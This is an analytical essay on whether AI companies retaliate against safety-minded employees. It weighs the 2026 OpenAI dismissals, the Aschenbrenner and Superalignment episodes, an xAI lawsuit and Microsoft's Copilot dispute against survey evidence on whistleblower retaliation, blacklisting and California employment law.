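OpenAI has a reasonable defense against the broad charge that it punishes people for their opinions. Hundreds of its employees signed the petition, and there is no sign that it dismissed them in any number, so it is unlikely that wanting a slower pace was enough to lose someone a job. But the three were more prominent than most signatories, and Korbak and Balesni worked much more closely with outsiders. A better comparison would be with the other employees who dealt with METR and Redwood that summer. OpenAI has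 not said how many there were, what they shared, or whether it investigated them.

OpenAI has given the same basic explanation since 1 October, that the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which counts somewhat in its favor. But this explanation is broad enough to cover both a message to an evaluator and an email opened by mistake, and the details OpenAI has added are hard to reconcile with what the researchers say it told them. Korbak says he was given one reason, his communication with METR, but OpenAI's comments to Fortune did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. If each of the three broke the rules several times in other ways, it is strange that nobody mentioned this to Korbak when he was fired. A possible innocent explanation is that managers often say as little as possible in exit meetings, on legal advice.

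The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. Since January, OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns had listed unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so staff knew that a limit existed. But OpenAI had authorized METR to see internal records, and Korbak would have needed to know where that authorization ended. Only the written terms of the investigation, if specific enough, could show whether he knew.

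Wang's case depends much less on the clarity of the rules, since anyone would understand that an executive's private email is off limits. She says it was an accident. Her account is also probably the easiest of the three to check. An access log would show whether she opened one message or 50, and IT records would show when she asked for her access to be removed.

If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI openly dismissed him for what he told METR, and he and OpenAI disagree about what he said. If he passed on details of a model's design that METR didn't need, OpenAI was enforcing confidentiality. But if he told METR things about the incident that OpenAI found embarrassing, OpenAI punished him for speaking out, whichever policy it cited.

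In my view, the public evidence doesn't justify confidence in either side. OpenAI's consistent explanation and the many critics who kept their jobs count in its favor, but its reasons were unwritten and unspecific and the rules were unsettled, which favors the researchers. If other people sent METR similar material and kept their jobs, OpenAI would struggle to explain why it dismissed Korbak.

Even a strong factual case might fail in court, because California's whistleblower laws don't cover reports to an evaluator such as METR. Dismissing someone purely for talking to METR could therefore be retaliation in the ordinary sense and still be lawful. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also warned their managers of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and could show that the warning contributed to the decision. Balesni says he discussed his monitorability work with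 board members and senior executives, but he has not said publicly whether those discussions included such a warning.

### What each side has kept back, and what followed

OpenAI has not said which policies the three allegedly broke, what information they allegedly mishandled, or who received it. According to Bot Mutiny, the company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies were involved or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns. It also has not explained who ran the investigation or what started it. An investigation that began as a search for The Information's source and came across unrelated breaches would support OpenAI's account, while one that began because a manager asked for a search of the three researchers' messages over their September posts would support theirs.

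The researchers have left gaps as well. They have not published their messages to METR, any written approval for what they shared, or the names of the senior people who they say supported Balesni's work. None of them responded to NPR's interview requests. Their confidentiality agreements may prevent them from publishing much of this, and a person who expects to sue has good reason to stay quiet. They could still say publicly that they consent to OpenAI releasing its findings about them. OpenAI would then find it harder to cite their privacy as a reason for silence. (Balesni's invitation to write to them directly doesn't go that far.)

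METR should know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. Its silence is weak evidence for either side, because it probably has confidentiality duties and depends on OpenAI for access. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded from the episode that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review by 11 October, and no review or lawsuit appears to have become public by early December. The absence of a lawsuit means little this early, because employees generally have three years to sue under California's main whistleblower statute and many disputes end in private settlements.

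The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end or heavily restrict its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November. The letter had asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organizations, and the protocol for assessors' discussions with employees supplies at least some. The protocol also fits the researchers' claim that the rules were still unsettled when OpenAI dismissed them, though a company might equally write a more detailed protocol after employees broke an adequate rule.

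Wang wrote that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In a similar dispute that February, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by the radio station KFGO. Tech Brew (2026) identified the executive as Ryan Beiermeister. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

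These cases may not show a pattern. A company with several thousand employees presumably dismisses many people a year, and reporters write about the few who had criticized it. Suppose OpenAI dismissed 30 people for mishandling information in 2026 and three of them were critics. That would not be suspicious if a tenth of the staff were also critics. It would look much worse if those three were the only people dismissed for that reason. OpenAI could publish how many people it dismissed for mishandling information without naming anyone.

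### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to the news site Silicon UK, but it was unclear what information either man had allegedly leaked.

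Aschenbrenner gave his own version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so.

The allegedly leaked document was a different one, a set of ideas about preparing for very advanced AI. Aschenbrenner said he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for feedback, and that colleagues often shared ideas this way. He also said that before OpenAI dismissed him, its investigators questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

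His most important claim is that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning for the document if he had not written the security memo. If someone at the company did say this, the memo was a but-for cause of his dismissal, and there is no need to infer the cause from timing. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that July that his concerns had not led to his departure. A recording or written notes of the exit meeting could settle whether the company made the statement.

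Izmailov's case is a partial comparison. He worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team, but he isn't known to have criticized the company. If both men shared similar material, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI treated leakers alike. But outsiders can't tell whether the cases were comparable without knowing what each man shared. The investigators' reports on the two men, the document itself and OpenAI's early 2024 rules on sharing drafts would show whether they were.

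Even if Aschenbrenner was right about why OpenAI fired him, he might not have had a legal claim. California had no special protection for AI safety staff in 2024, and weak security isn't necessarily illegal. He would have had to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation of law.

By 2026, it was public knowledge that OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher after he shared a document with outsiders, so Korbak and Balesni had reason to be careful. But OpenAI had also had more than two years to spell out what safety researchers could share. Its January policy forbade "unauthorized" disclosure, which leaves unclear what counts as authorized.

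### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

In June 2026, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX. According to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), Kim claims that he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders about risks from its chatbot, Grok, and argued for stronger safeguards, and that the company dismissed him for it. His reported concerns included security vulnerabilities, dangerous outputs, misinformation and bias. As of 11 June, xAI had not publicly responded in detail to the specific allegations, and no court had tested them.

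Timing may be stronger evidence here than in the OpenAI cases. Kim was due to discuss some of his concerns internally, according to a Reuters report that iTech Post cites, but his employment ended first. A company that wanted to keep colleagues from hearing him would have had a reason to act before the discussion. But if xAI made its decision before anyone scheduled the discussion, the order of events would be a coincidence.

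It's too early to apply the other tests. Without a detailed explanation from xAI, nobody can check whether its account has changed, whether Kim broke a clear rule, or how the company treated other engineers who did the same.

Kim reportedly raised his concerns inside xAI. California law can protect internal complaints, but this depends largely on their subject. His complaints about bias and misinformation would probably be protected only if he reasonably believed that xAI was breaking a law. A warning about dangerous outputs, such as help with making a biological weapon, might be protected under SB 53 if his job included managing such risks.

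A lawsuit has a large advantage over an argument on X because a court can order both sides to hand over documents. The most useful documents would be Kim's written warnings, his performance reviews from before and after them, the invitation to the planned discussion, and the first message in which anyone at xAI proposed dismissing him. The public may never see them, since the parties could settle. If Kim's contract contains an arbitration clause, xAI could also try to move the dispute to a private hearing.

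### Whether the dismissals silenced colleagues

The outcome of a retaliation case doesn't show whether the employer's staff have been frightened into silence. Even if Korbak sent METR something he clearly should not have, his former colleagues don't know what it was, so they can't compare their own messages with it.

Wang says that she reported her own mistake within minutes. After her dismissal, colleagues who believe her may conclude that it is safer to say nothing about an accident, which would make it harder for OpenAI to fix the cause. American aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for decades by generally waiving penalties for pilots who accidentally break a rule and promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA.

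There is little direct evidence of a chilling effect. The three researchers had already left the company when they wrote about their colleagues' fear, so they must have relied on what people told them. Forlini described continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff in the week after the firings, which suggests that some of them were still talking about it, perhaps only in private.

The evidence from 2024 is mixed on whether OpenAI's dismissal of Aschenbrenner discouraged other employees from speaking out. The open letter asking for a right to warn the public appeared about two months later, so the dismissal had evidently not silenced everyone. The current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously, but they may have been more worried about losing their shares under the company's exit agreements, which were in the news at the time, than about being dismissed. Kokotajlo did not blame Aschenbrenner's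 dismissal for the chilling effect he described that summer (Fortune).

Personnel files could show why OpenAI or xAI dismissed someone, but not how colleagues reacted. Better evidence of that would be how often researchers wrote to METR before and after 1 October, and how many concerns they raised with managers or on the anonymous reporting line. OpenAI probably has most of these figures already. A fall would be ambiguous, because the Hugging Face investigation was ending anyway and researchers had less to discuss, but a steady or rising number of concerns would be fairly good evidence against the researchers' claim.

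## Penalties short of dismissal: sidelining at work and lost standing among peers

Subtle retaliation can leave a critic's title and salary unchanged, so few people outside her team will notice it. It is also harder to study than dismissal, which happens on a specific date.

### How sidelining works

A researcher might tell a vice president that the safety tests for a new model are too weak. A month later, her manager might give the next round of tests to a colleague, saying that she already has too much to do. Without the project, she would no longer need its computing budget and would have no obvious reason to attend the launch meetings. By the end of the year she would have less to show for her time, and a fair-minded reviewer might well give her a lower rating. Only the manager's decision to reassign the tests would need a bad motive, since the rest would more or less follow from it.

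Losing computing power hurts more at a frontier AI company than in most workplaces, because a researcher who can't run large experiments may have nothing to report. But these companies rarely have enough chips for everyone, so managers routinely refuse requests and can often say truthfully that another project needed the capacity more.

Companies limit who can see launch plans, usually to protect secrets. If a manager drops an employee from a mailing list, the employee may not know that the list still exists. When a company blocks a critical paper, it can say that the work would help competitors or isn't good enough, which was part of the dispute at Google in 2020.

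Poor reviews may be the most ambiguous of these penalties. Someone who spends weeks pressing a concern may really fall behind on her assigned work, and her colleagues may find her difficult. But a manager annoyed with her might also mark her down without realizing why, which would still penalize her for speaking out, though no email would record it.

The law offers limited help. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), a report by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, concluded that informal reprisals, such as giving someone an office's less desirable duties, may often be legal. California's courts offer somewhat more help by letting an employee combine a series of small injuries into one claim.

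### How often people who report misconduct say it happens

The largest surveys cover workplaces in general rather than AI companies, and research on whistleblowing is limited. Marcia Miceli and Janet Near, two leading researchers in the field, wrote in 2005 that public interest was "far outpacing the growth of careful scholarly inquiry" (quoted in *The Health Consequences of Speaking Out*, 2012).

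The Ethics Resource Center's *NBES 2013* (2014) breaks down retaliation at American companies, using a survey with 6,420 responses. Among people who had reported misconduct at work, 21% said they had experienced retaliation. The survey asked about 13 forms of it, and people could name more than one. The right-hand column below multiplies each form's share by 21% to estimate how common it was among everyone who reported misconduct.

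| Form of retaliation | Share of those who experienced retaliation | Estimated share of all who reported misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor ignored them or treated them differently | 69% | 14% |
| Coworkers ignored them or treated them differently | 59% | 12% |
| Managers left them out of decisions and work | 54% | 11% |
| No promotion or raise | 47% | 10% |
| Cut in hours or pay | 29% | 6% |
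| Relocation or reassignment | 28% | 6% |
| Demotion | 21% | 4% |

Coldness and exclusion, which leave little paperwork, were much more common than demotions. These shares come from only about 350 people, since 41% of respondents had seen misconduct and 63% of those had reported it. The list also left out poor reviews, research budgets and blocked papers.

The same organization, renamed the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), later found in *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) that 79% of Americans who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. But the answer options had changed. In 2017 people could answer only yes or no, while in 2020 they could choose "Yes, after every report", "Yes, after some of the reports" or "No, I never experienced retaliation", and the researchers counted both kinds of yes. Someone who faced retaliation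 after only one of five reports might well have answered no to the old question. In *Spotlight on ECI Research*, an ECI researcher listed the new wording first among the possible reasons for the increase.

The 2020 sample is odd in other ways. It came from online panels during the pandemic, and 12% of the 3,320 American respondents described themselves as top management, such as chief executives. Among these top managers, 92% reported retaliation, compared with 45% of staff with no management role. About as many people reported that someone had damaged their property as reported a poor performance review (19% each), which is hard to believe of ordinary offices.

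By 2023 the American figure had fallen to 49%, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025), which drew on more than 2,800 employees. Between 2017 and 2020, the rate at which people reported misconduct rose from 69% to 86% in the organization's earlier publication but fell from 75% to 71% in the later one. The two presumably used different questions, so small trends in these surveys deserve little trust.

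The Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed random samples of federal employees, which makes its results more reliable, and Near and Miceli have based much of their research on these surveys. In 1983 the board asked people whose employer knew they had reported waste or illegality how being identified had affected them personally. In the 14 agencies it had also surveyed in 1980, 53% said nothing had happened, compared with 55% in 1980, and 23% described a reprisal or a threat of one, compared with 20%. About 11% said in 1980 that management had given them credit.

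The 1980 respondents mostly described subtle reprisals, such as worse duties, lower appraisals and missed promotions. Formal transfers were more common in 1983, but only 55 people described an actual reprisal that year, too few to establish a trend. Threats weren't always carried out. Of the people threatened in 1983, 44% said the threat was of a poor appraisal, but only 4% of those who said they had suffered a reprisal got one.

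The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compared surveys from 1992 and 2010, the second with about 42,000 respondents. In both years, about a third of those whose employers had identified them as the source of a report perceived a threat, a reprisal or both. The board warned that these were perceptions, not legal findings, and that the margin of error could reach five percentage points because few respondents had reported anything.

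Roughly a fifth to a half of people who report misconduct believe they suffered for it, and the better-designed surveys put the share in the lower part of that range. Applying this to AI companies takes some guesswork. Federal employees are hard to fire, which may encourage managers to sideline them instead. AI researchers are easier to fire but harder to replace. Surveys of employed people also miss anyone who was pushed out and hasn't found another job.

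*Spotlight on ECI Research* cites older data in which 12% of people who reported to one place experienced retaliation, against 80% of those who reported to six. These figures may not be a reason to report to fewer places, because people also go to more places after the first one punishes them. In the 2013 survey, 40% of those who eventually reported outside their company said that the company had retaliated after their first internal report.

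The Ethics Research Center's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015) found retaliation rates of 4% at companies with the most effective ethics programs and 53% at companies without effective ones. But one of the six signs of an effective program was that employees felt free to question management without fear. A company where employees feel that way will have little perceived retaliation almost by definition, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a new hotline or training course would achieve.

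### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to this, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

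How badly OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant, and one source said the team never got a clear definition. OpenAI owed 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. At an even pace, the team should have had about 4% by May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded it. If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, it owed even less by then. The sources said the team got nothing close to 20%, which doesn't settle whether it got 4%. In August 2024, Sam Altman described the commitment as covering safety work across the whole company, which was broader than the original announcement sounded.

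Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that it had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He described a disagreement about the company's priorities and didn't say anyone had punished him. His public criticism came after the refusals, so it can't have caused them. He had presumably objected in private long before, but no public evidence links any of those objections to a refusal.

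The best evidence for punishment is that five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after Sutskever's vote to fire Altman in November 2023. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had troubled the team from the start. Even if the five are right, there are other explanations. Sutskever stopped working at the company after Altman's return, and the sources said nobody else on the team had the influence to win arguments over computing power. OpenAI was also short of capacity, and had paused new ChatGPT subscriptions that month. If executives did want revenge, it was probably for the vote rather than for any warning about safety.

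After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him publicly and set out a plan that emphasized testing the models OpenAI was building over theorizing about future ones. There is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI disappointed Leike's team, but it suggests a change of priorities more than a punishment. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know how often OpenAI refused similar requests from teams that hadn't complained.

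### What happened when teams closed

OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained on the Superalignment team and, Goldman (2024) reported, folded the team's work into broader research. By August, several more safety researchers had left OpenAI, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the cofounder John Schulman (Fortune lists others). Sidelining may not explain all of these departures. Schulman wrote that he was leaving to concentrate on alignment research at Anthropic, not for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in that research. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic three months earlier, was far more critical of the same leaders.

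OpenAI later closed two other teams with related work. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very advanced AI, closed in October 2024 as its head, Miles Brundage, left voluntarily. He said he left partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Neither closure looks much like a penalty for the team's leader, though reorganizations can treat junior members quite differently.

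Platformer saw a pattern in such closures at Meta, Google and Twitter even before these two. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, gradually loses interest and cuts their funding. Some of them then complain in public, and the company breaks up the team, saying that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The funding cuts come before the public complaints, so they can't be punishment for them. The breakup could be, but a company that had already lost interest might have closed the team anyway. The pattern is also subject to selection bias, because a team that closes without a public row rarely makes the news.

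When a company closes a team, the new assignments of members who raised objections can be compared with those of their teammates. If the company breaks up a team of 25, and the five members who had objected to a launch get worse assignments than the other 20, a general change of priorities doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI hasn't published where it sent the staff of its disbanded Superalignment team or what work it gave them.

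### Shane Jones at Microsoft

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, was trying to get the company to fix Copilot Designer, its image generator. The tool used DALL-E 3, a model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. Jones said that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualized image of a woman, and that other prompts produced images of violence or underage drinking. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reported that Microsoft first advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did.

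Jones then posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. By his account, a manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete it, and he "reluctantly did". In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. He had also met Senate staff and contacted Washington state's attorney general. According to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, Jones said that he had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that Microsoft had refused. He also wanted the company to warn users and to stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone.

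Microsoft suppressed Jones's speech, at least for a while, but this isn't clearly retaliation. He didn't describe losing projects, pay or rank in these accounts, and he still worked at Microsoft when he wrote the letters. The company said it appreciated his effort and had recommended its internal channels. A lawyer might also have had an ordinary reason to object to an employee publicly criticizing a partner's product, particularly if the post could help people get around its safeguards. The lawyers' message to his manager might show whether they were worried about that risk or only about embarrassment.

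Even a mild order can discourage an employee who is less confident than Jones. He went on to raise his concerns with the regulator and the board, and nobody seems to have stopped him. A junior engineer who heard that the legal department wanted her post taken down might reasonably have dropped the subject. Only records from the following years could show whether Jones's persistence hurt his later reviews or promotion prospects.

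### Colleagues, friends and housemates

Colleagues can make a critic's life unpleasant without any manager asking them to. In the 2013 survey, 43% of the people who experienced retaliation said that coworkers had verbally abused them, and 49% said that managers had.

At AI companies, friendship and work often overlap. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area knew one another before AI companies hired them. They share houses, go to the same conferences and parties, and sometimes date. A researcher who wants to tell a journalist about a badly run safety test may live with the person who ran it. Her friends may own shares that could lose value if the story spreads.

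Some of this loss happens without ill will. When a researcher leaves a company, confidentiality rules stop her friends there from talking to her about most of their work. They may see less of her because it is awkward, which to her could look the same as shunning.

A critic can also lose standing with colleagues and outside campaigners at the same time. Colleagues may think she betrayed them by taking an argument outside the company. Campaigners who want AI development to stop may ask why she spent years helping to build the models and why she kept her shares. Someone who stays and argues from the inside is less likely to be accused of betrayal, but more likely to be criticized for helping to build the models and profiting from them.

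People judge a critic partly by why they think she spoke. Brotzeller, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2025), in *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers’ Moral Characters*, argue from three studies that this is why some people see whistleblowers as heroes and others see them as traitors. In the first study, 201 participants attributed motives to whistleblowers that included concern for others, competition and self-interest. When an AI researcher resigns over safety and joins a rival, former colleagues can easily call it a career move, even though she may be following her conscience.

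Some critics received more support than hostility. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike courteously, although public courtesy is easy for a company. Goldman reported that Leike ended his resignation posts by telling OpenAI's staff he was counting on them to change the company's culture, which suggests that he still thought he had allies there. Former colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported Jacob Coxon. AI employees have written far more in public about shares and safety than about lost friendships. This may be because few friendships ended, or because people don't want to discuss their friends with reporters.

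### Studies of whistleblowers' mental health

In a peer-reviewed Dutch study, van der Velden (2018) gave standard questionnaires to 27 whistleblowers and compared them with similar members of the general population, people with work disabilities and cancer patients. About 85% of the whistleblowers had severe or very severe symptoms of at least one kind, such as anxiety, depression or trouble sleeping, and 48% reached clinical levels. General mental health problems were about as common among the whistleblowers as among the cancer patients, and much more common than in the other two groups. Tilburg University's *Whistleblowers often suffer from severe psychological problems* (2018) describes this as the first comparative study of whistleblowers to use validated questionnaires.

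The 48% figure represents 13 of the 27 participants. The participants were also volunteers, and someone whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem may not think of herself as a whistleblower, let alone join a study of them. Whistleblower Network News' *Diagnosing Retaliation* has the same limitation. It describes interviews with 72 former whistleblowers by Jackie Garrick, who founded a support organization after reporting misconduct at the Defense Department. People who contact such an organization have usually had a bad time. These studies show that some whistleblowers suffer badly, but not what share do.

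Surveys of random samples have examined the health of people bullied at work for any reason, not only for speaking out. *Prevalence and nature of workplace bullying and harassment* covered 3,839 people in England, of whom 444 had experienced bullying or harassment in the past year. Of those 444, 29% had a common mental disorder, such as depression or an anxiety disorder, in the week before the survey, compared with 13% of everyone else. The gap remained large after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups.

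Bullying probably explains part of this gap, but poor mental health also raises the risk of being bullied. *Mental Health Problems as a Risk Factor for Workplace Bullying*, a Swedish study, cites a pooled analysis of seven earlier studies, with more than 18,000 participants, which found that people who already had mental health problems had 1.74 times the odds of being bullied later. A single survey of whistleblowers can't separate these effects, because it has no measure of their health before they spoke out. For the same reason, nobody should treat a particular critic's illness or death as evidence that an employer retaliated.

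The evidence for AI employees is even more indirect. Many have savings and good prospects, which should make these penalties easier to bear. But they may also believe that their warning concerns millions of lives, in which case being ignored could be harder to bear than being snubbed. No study seems to have measured either effect.

### Records that could reveal sidelining

Companies keep many of the records that could show whether a manager sidelined someone:

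- Performance reviews from before and after the complaint, especially any draft that the manager wrote before learning of it.
- Requests for computing power, with the decision and reason for each, for the critic's team and for similar teams.
- Dated changes to project assignments, meeting invitations and permission to open documents.
- The time that each paper spent in publication review, and the changes that reviewers demanded.

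Complainants already use reviews in this way. In a 2026 letter to Meta, Senate Judiciary Committee chair Grassley relayed an allegation that the company had dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with his office. The complaint described their earlier evaluations as "exemplary". If that is accurate, Meta could not easily blame long-standing poor performance, but good reviews don't rule out another reason for the dismissals, such as a leak.

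A before-and-after comparison works better with a second group. Suppose managers approve 12 of a safety team's 20 requests for extra computing power in the six months before it objects to a launch, and six of 20 in the six months after. The team's approval rate has fallen from 60% to 30%. Over the same period, the rate for similar teams falls from 55% to 45% because chips have become scarcer. The shortage would account for ten points of the safety team's 30-point drop, leaving 20 points to explain.

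Even that gap could easily be due to chance, because with so few requests the margin of error is about 30 points. If a company pooled 20 such complaints and found the same average gap, chance would be an unlikely explanation. An auditor or regulator with access to company-wide data could therefore find a pattern of sidelining that no single employee could prove.

If approvals of a team's requests started falling three months before it objected, the objection didn't cause the fall, and the team may have been objecting to the shortage. A team that has just found a problem may also ask for larger experiments than before.

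An employee usually can't see most of this without a lawsuit. She can keep dated notes about her own treatment, but copying reviews or budget records to a personal computer may break the company's confidentiality rules and give it a legitimate reason to dismiss her.

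## Whether critics can find work in the industry again

An employee who loses her job for speaking out loses much less if another AI company hires her a month later. If the other companies quietly turn her down, she may have to leave the field.

### How blacklisting could work without a list

Hiring managers often make back-channel calls to people a candidate didn't list as references. Suppose a researcher who objected to a launch at her old company lists two friendly colleagues as references. The hiring manager instead messages a friend of his who worked near her. The friend says she is brilliant but a bit of a handful, and the manager picks the other finalist. Nobody has lied or mentioned the launch, and the manager may sincerely think he was judging her temperament.

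A recruiter can rule out a critic before an employer considers her. Outside recruiters usually earn a fee only when a client hires their candidate, so a recruiter with two similar candidates has a reason to put forward the one who has never been in the news.

Business ties can also make it harder for a critic to get hired. A startup that might want a former frontier researcher may share investors with the company she left, or depend on its models. The startup's founder could turn her down just to avoid annoying the investors or the company, even if neither has ever mentioned her. Founders who used to work together can also warn each other about someone privately.

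These conversations make it much more likely that every company will reject a critic, because several employers may hear the same story. Suppose each of five frontier AI companies has a 40% chance of rejecting her because of her past. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 1% (0.4⁵). But if all five call the same former manager, and there is a 40% chance that he puts them off, the chance that all five reject her rises to 40%.

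A company can refuse to hire a critic without blacklisting them. Chan reported that OpenAI publicly described its October 2026 dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", so any hiring manager who follows the news already has a reason to distrust Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A company that turned one of them down might be worried about leaks and have no objection to critics. The applicant probably couldn't tell whether the reason was fear of leaks or their criticism.

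### The no-poach agreements

Technology companies have secretly coordinated on hiring before. In 2010 Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar settled a federal antitrust case over agreements between pairs of them not to recruit each other's staff. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements*, senior executives made and managed these agreements, which were not limited by location, job type or duration. Several of the companies kept internal "Do Not Call" lists for their recruiters.

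The settlement banned the six companies for five years from any agreement that stopped anyone from competing for employees. They admitted no wrongdoing. Google said there was no evidence that its policy had "hindered hiring or affected wages", according to eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*.

Employees also sued, and the federal judge in their case, Lucy Koh, described how executives enforced the agreements (*In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, 2014). Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, told Google's cofounder Sergey Brin that hiring a single member of one Apple team "means war". When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee in 2007, Jobs complained and Google fired the recruiter within the hour. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, wanted staff to share the company's list with competitors only verbally, to avoid "a paper trail over which we can be sued later".

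Koh rejected a proposed settlement of $324.5 million as too low. In 2015 she approved one of $415 million, in addition to $20 million that three other defendants had already agreed to pay. The class included 64,466 employees, and Koh (2015) put the average payment from the larger settlement at about $5,770. Together, the two settlements came to roughly 14% of the losses the employees' expert had estimated.

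One episode in the case came fairly close to blacklisting. In 2006 Google planned to open an engineering office in Paris under Jean-Marie Hullot, who had been a senior technologist at Apple. Hullot wanted to hire four people who had worked for him there. Three had left Apple, and the fourth had given notice. A Google executive, Alan Eustace, asked Jobs whether he minded, and Jobs replied that Apple would "strongly prefer that you not hire these guys".

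Jobs gave no reason, and Eustace didn't think it appropriate to ask. According to emails in Engadget's *Steve Jobs wasn't even okay with Google hiring former Apple engineers* (2014), Eustace told Hullot that he couldn't risk Google's relationship with Apple and that the team would have to find another company. Google gave up the Paris office. The emails became public about eight years later, through the lawsuit.

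As far as anyone knows, the engineers hadn't criticized Apple. But their case shows that a former employer could end someone's chances at another company with a one-line email, and that such an email can stay well hidden. The employees' lawyers reviewed more than 3.2 million pages of documents, and nobody has searched the AI companies' hiring records nearly as thoroughly. The lack of similar emails from AI companies is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

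However, blacklisting critics would differ from the no-poach agreements, which covered whole workforces and mainly restricted cold calls. An Apple engineer could in principle still apply to Google herself, whereas a blacklist would single out particular people and block their applications too.

The incentives also differ. Companies that stop bidding for each other's staff all save money on pay. A company that refuses to hire a rival's critic gives up a skilled worker, and most of the benefit goes to the rival, whose remaining employees see that criticism can hurt their careers. The company refusing to hire her would need a reason of its own, such as a fear that she would criticize it next. Several companies could separately reject her for that reason, and antitrust law generally doesn't forbid independent decisions.

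Coordination can also fail when one company refuses to join. Jobs asked Palm, which made phones, for a similar agreement and threatened it with patent litigation. Palm's chief executive refused, calling the idea wrong and probably illegal. Facebook turned down a truce with Google. After losing many people to Facebook, Google raised the base salary of all its salaried staff by 10% in 2010.

A blacklist in AI would be much less effective if one frontier company were happy to hire critics, as Anthropic was with Jan Leike. Fortune (2024) suggested that growing distrust of Altman and OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers.

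### What California law forbids

Section 1050 of the California Labor Code makes it a misdemeanor to use "any misrepresentation" to prevent, or try to prevent, a former employee from getting a job. Under section 1054, the former employee can also sue for three times her losses without first establishing criminal liability.

Section 1053 still allows a company to truthfully explain why someone left if another party specifically asks. If the company volunteers the explanation, that is prima facie evidence of a violation, so a court can find against the company unless the company rebuts that evidence.

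A manager who calls a rival company and falsely says that a critic stole files has probably broken this law. Most of the conversations described above would be harder to challenge, because "she went to the press" may be true and "a bit of a handful" is an opinion. According to a California law firm's page, *Former Employer Preventing Subsequent Employment by Representation Lying Defense Lawyer*, the critic has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to stop her from getting the job, and false statements made only to her former coworkers don't count.

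The law also stops applying once the new job starts, according to a California appeals court ruling reported in The HR Specialist's *No interference with obtaining employment if ex-employee already has job* (2019). If a critic loses her new job in the second week because of a former employer's lie, she would have to rely on another law, such as defamation.

California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, also bars employers from retaliating against an employee for a protected disclosure she made in a former job. In theory this could protect a job applicant from retaliation by a prospective employer, but she would have a harder case because the statute refers to employees.

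The biggest obstacle under any of these laws is getting evidence. A single applicant usually has only a polite rejection email, whereas the no-poach plaintiffs could build on a federal investigation.

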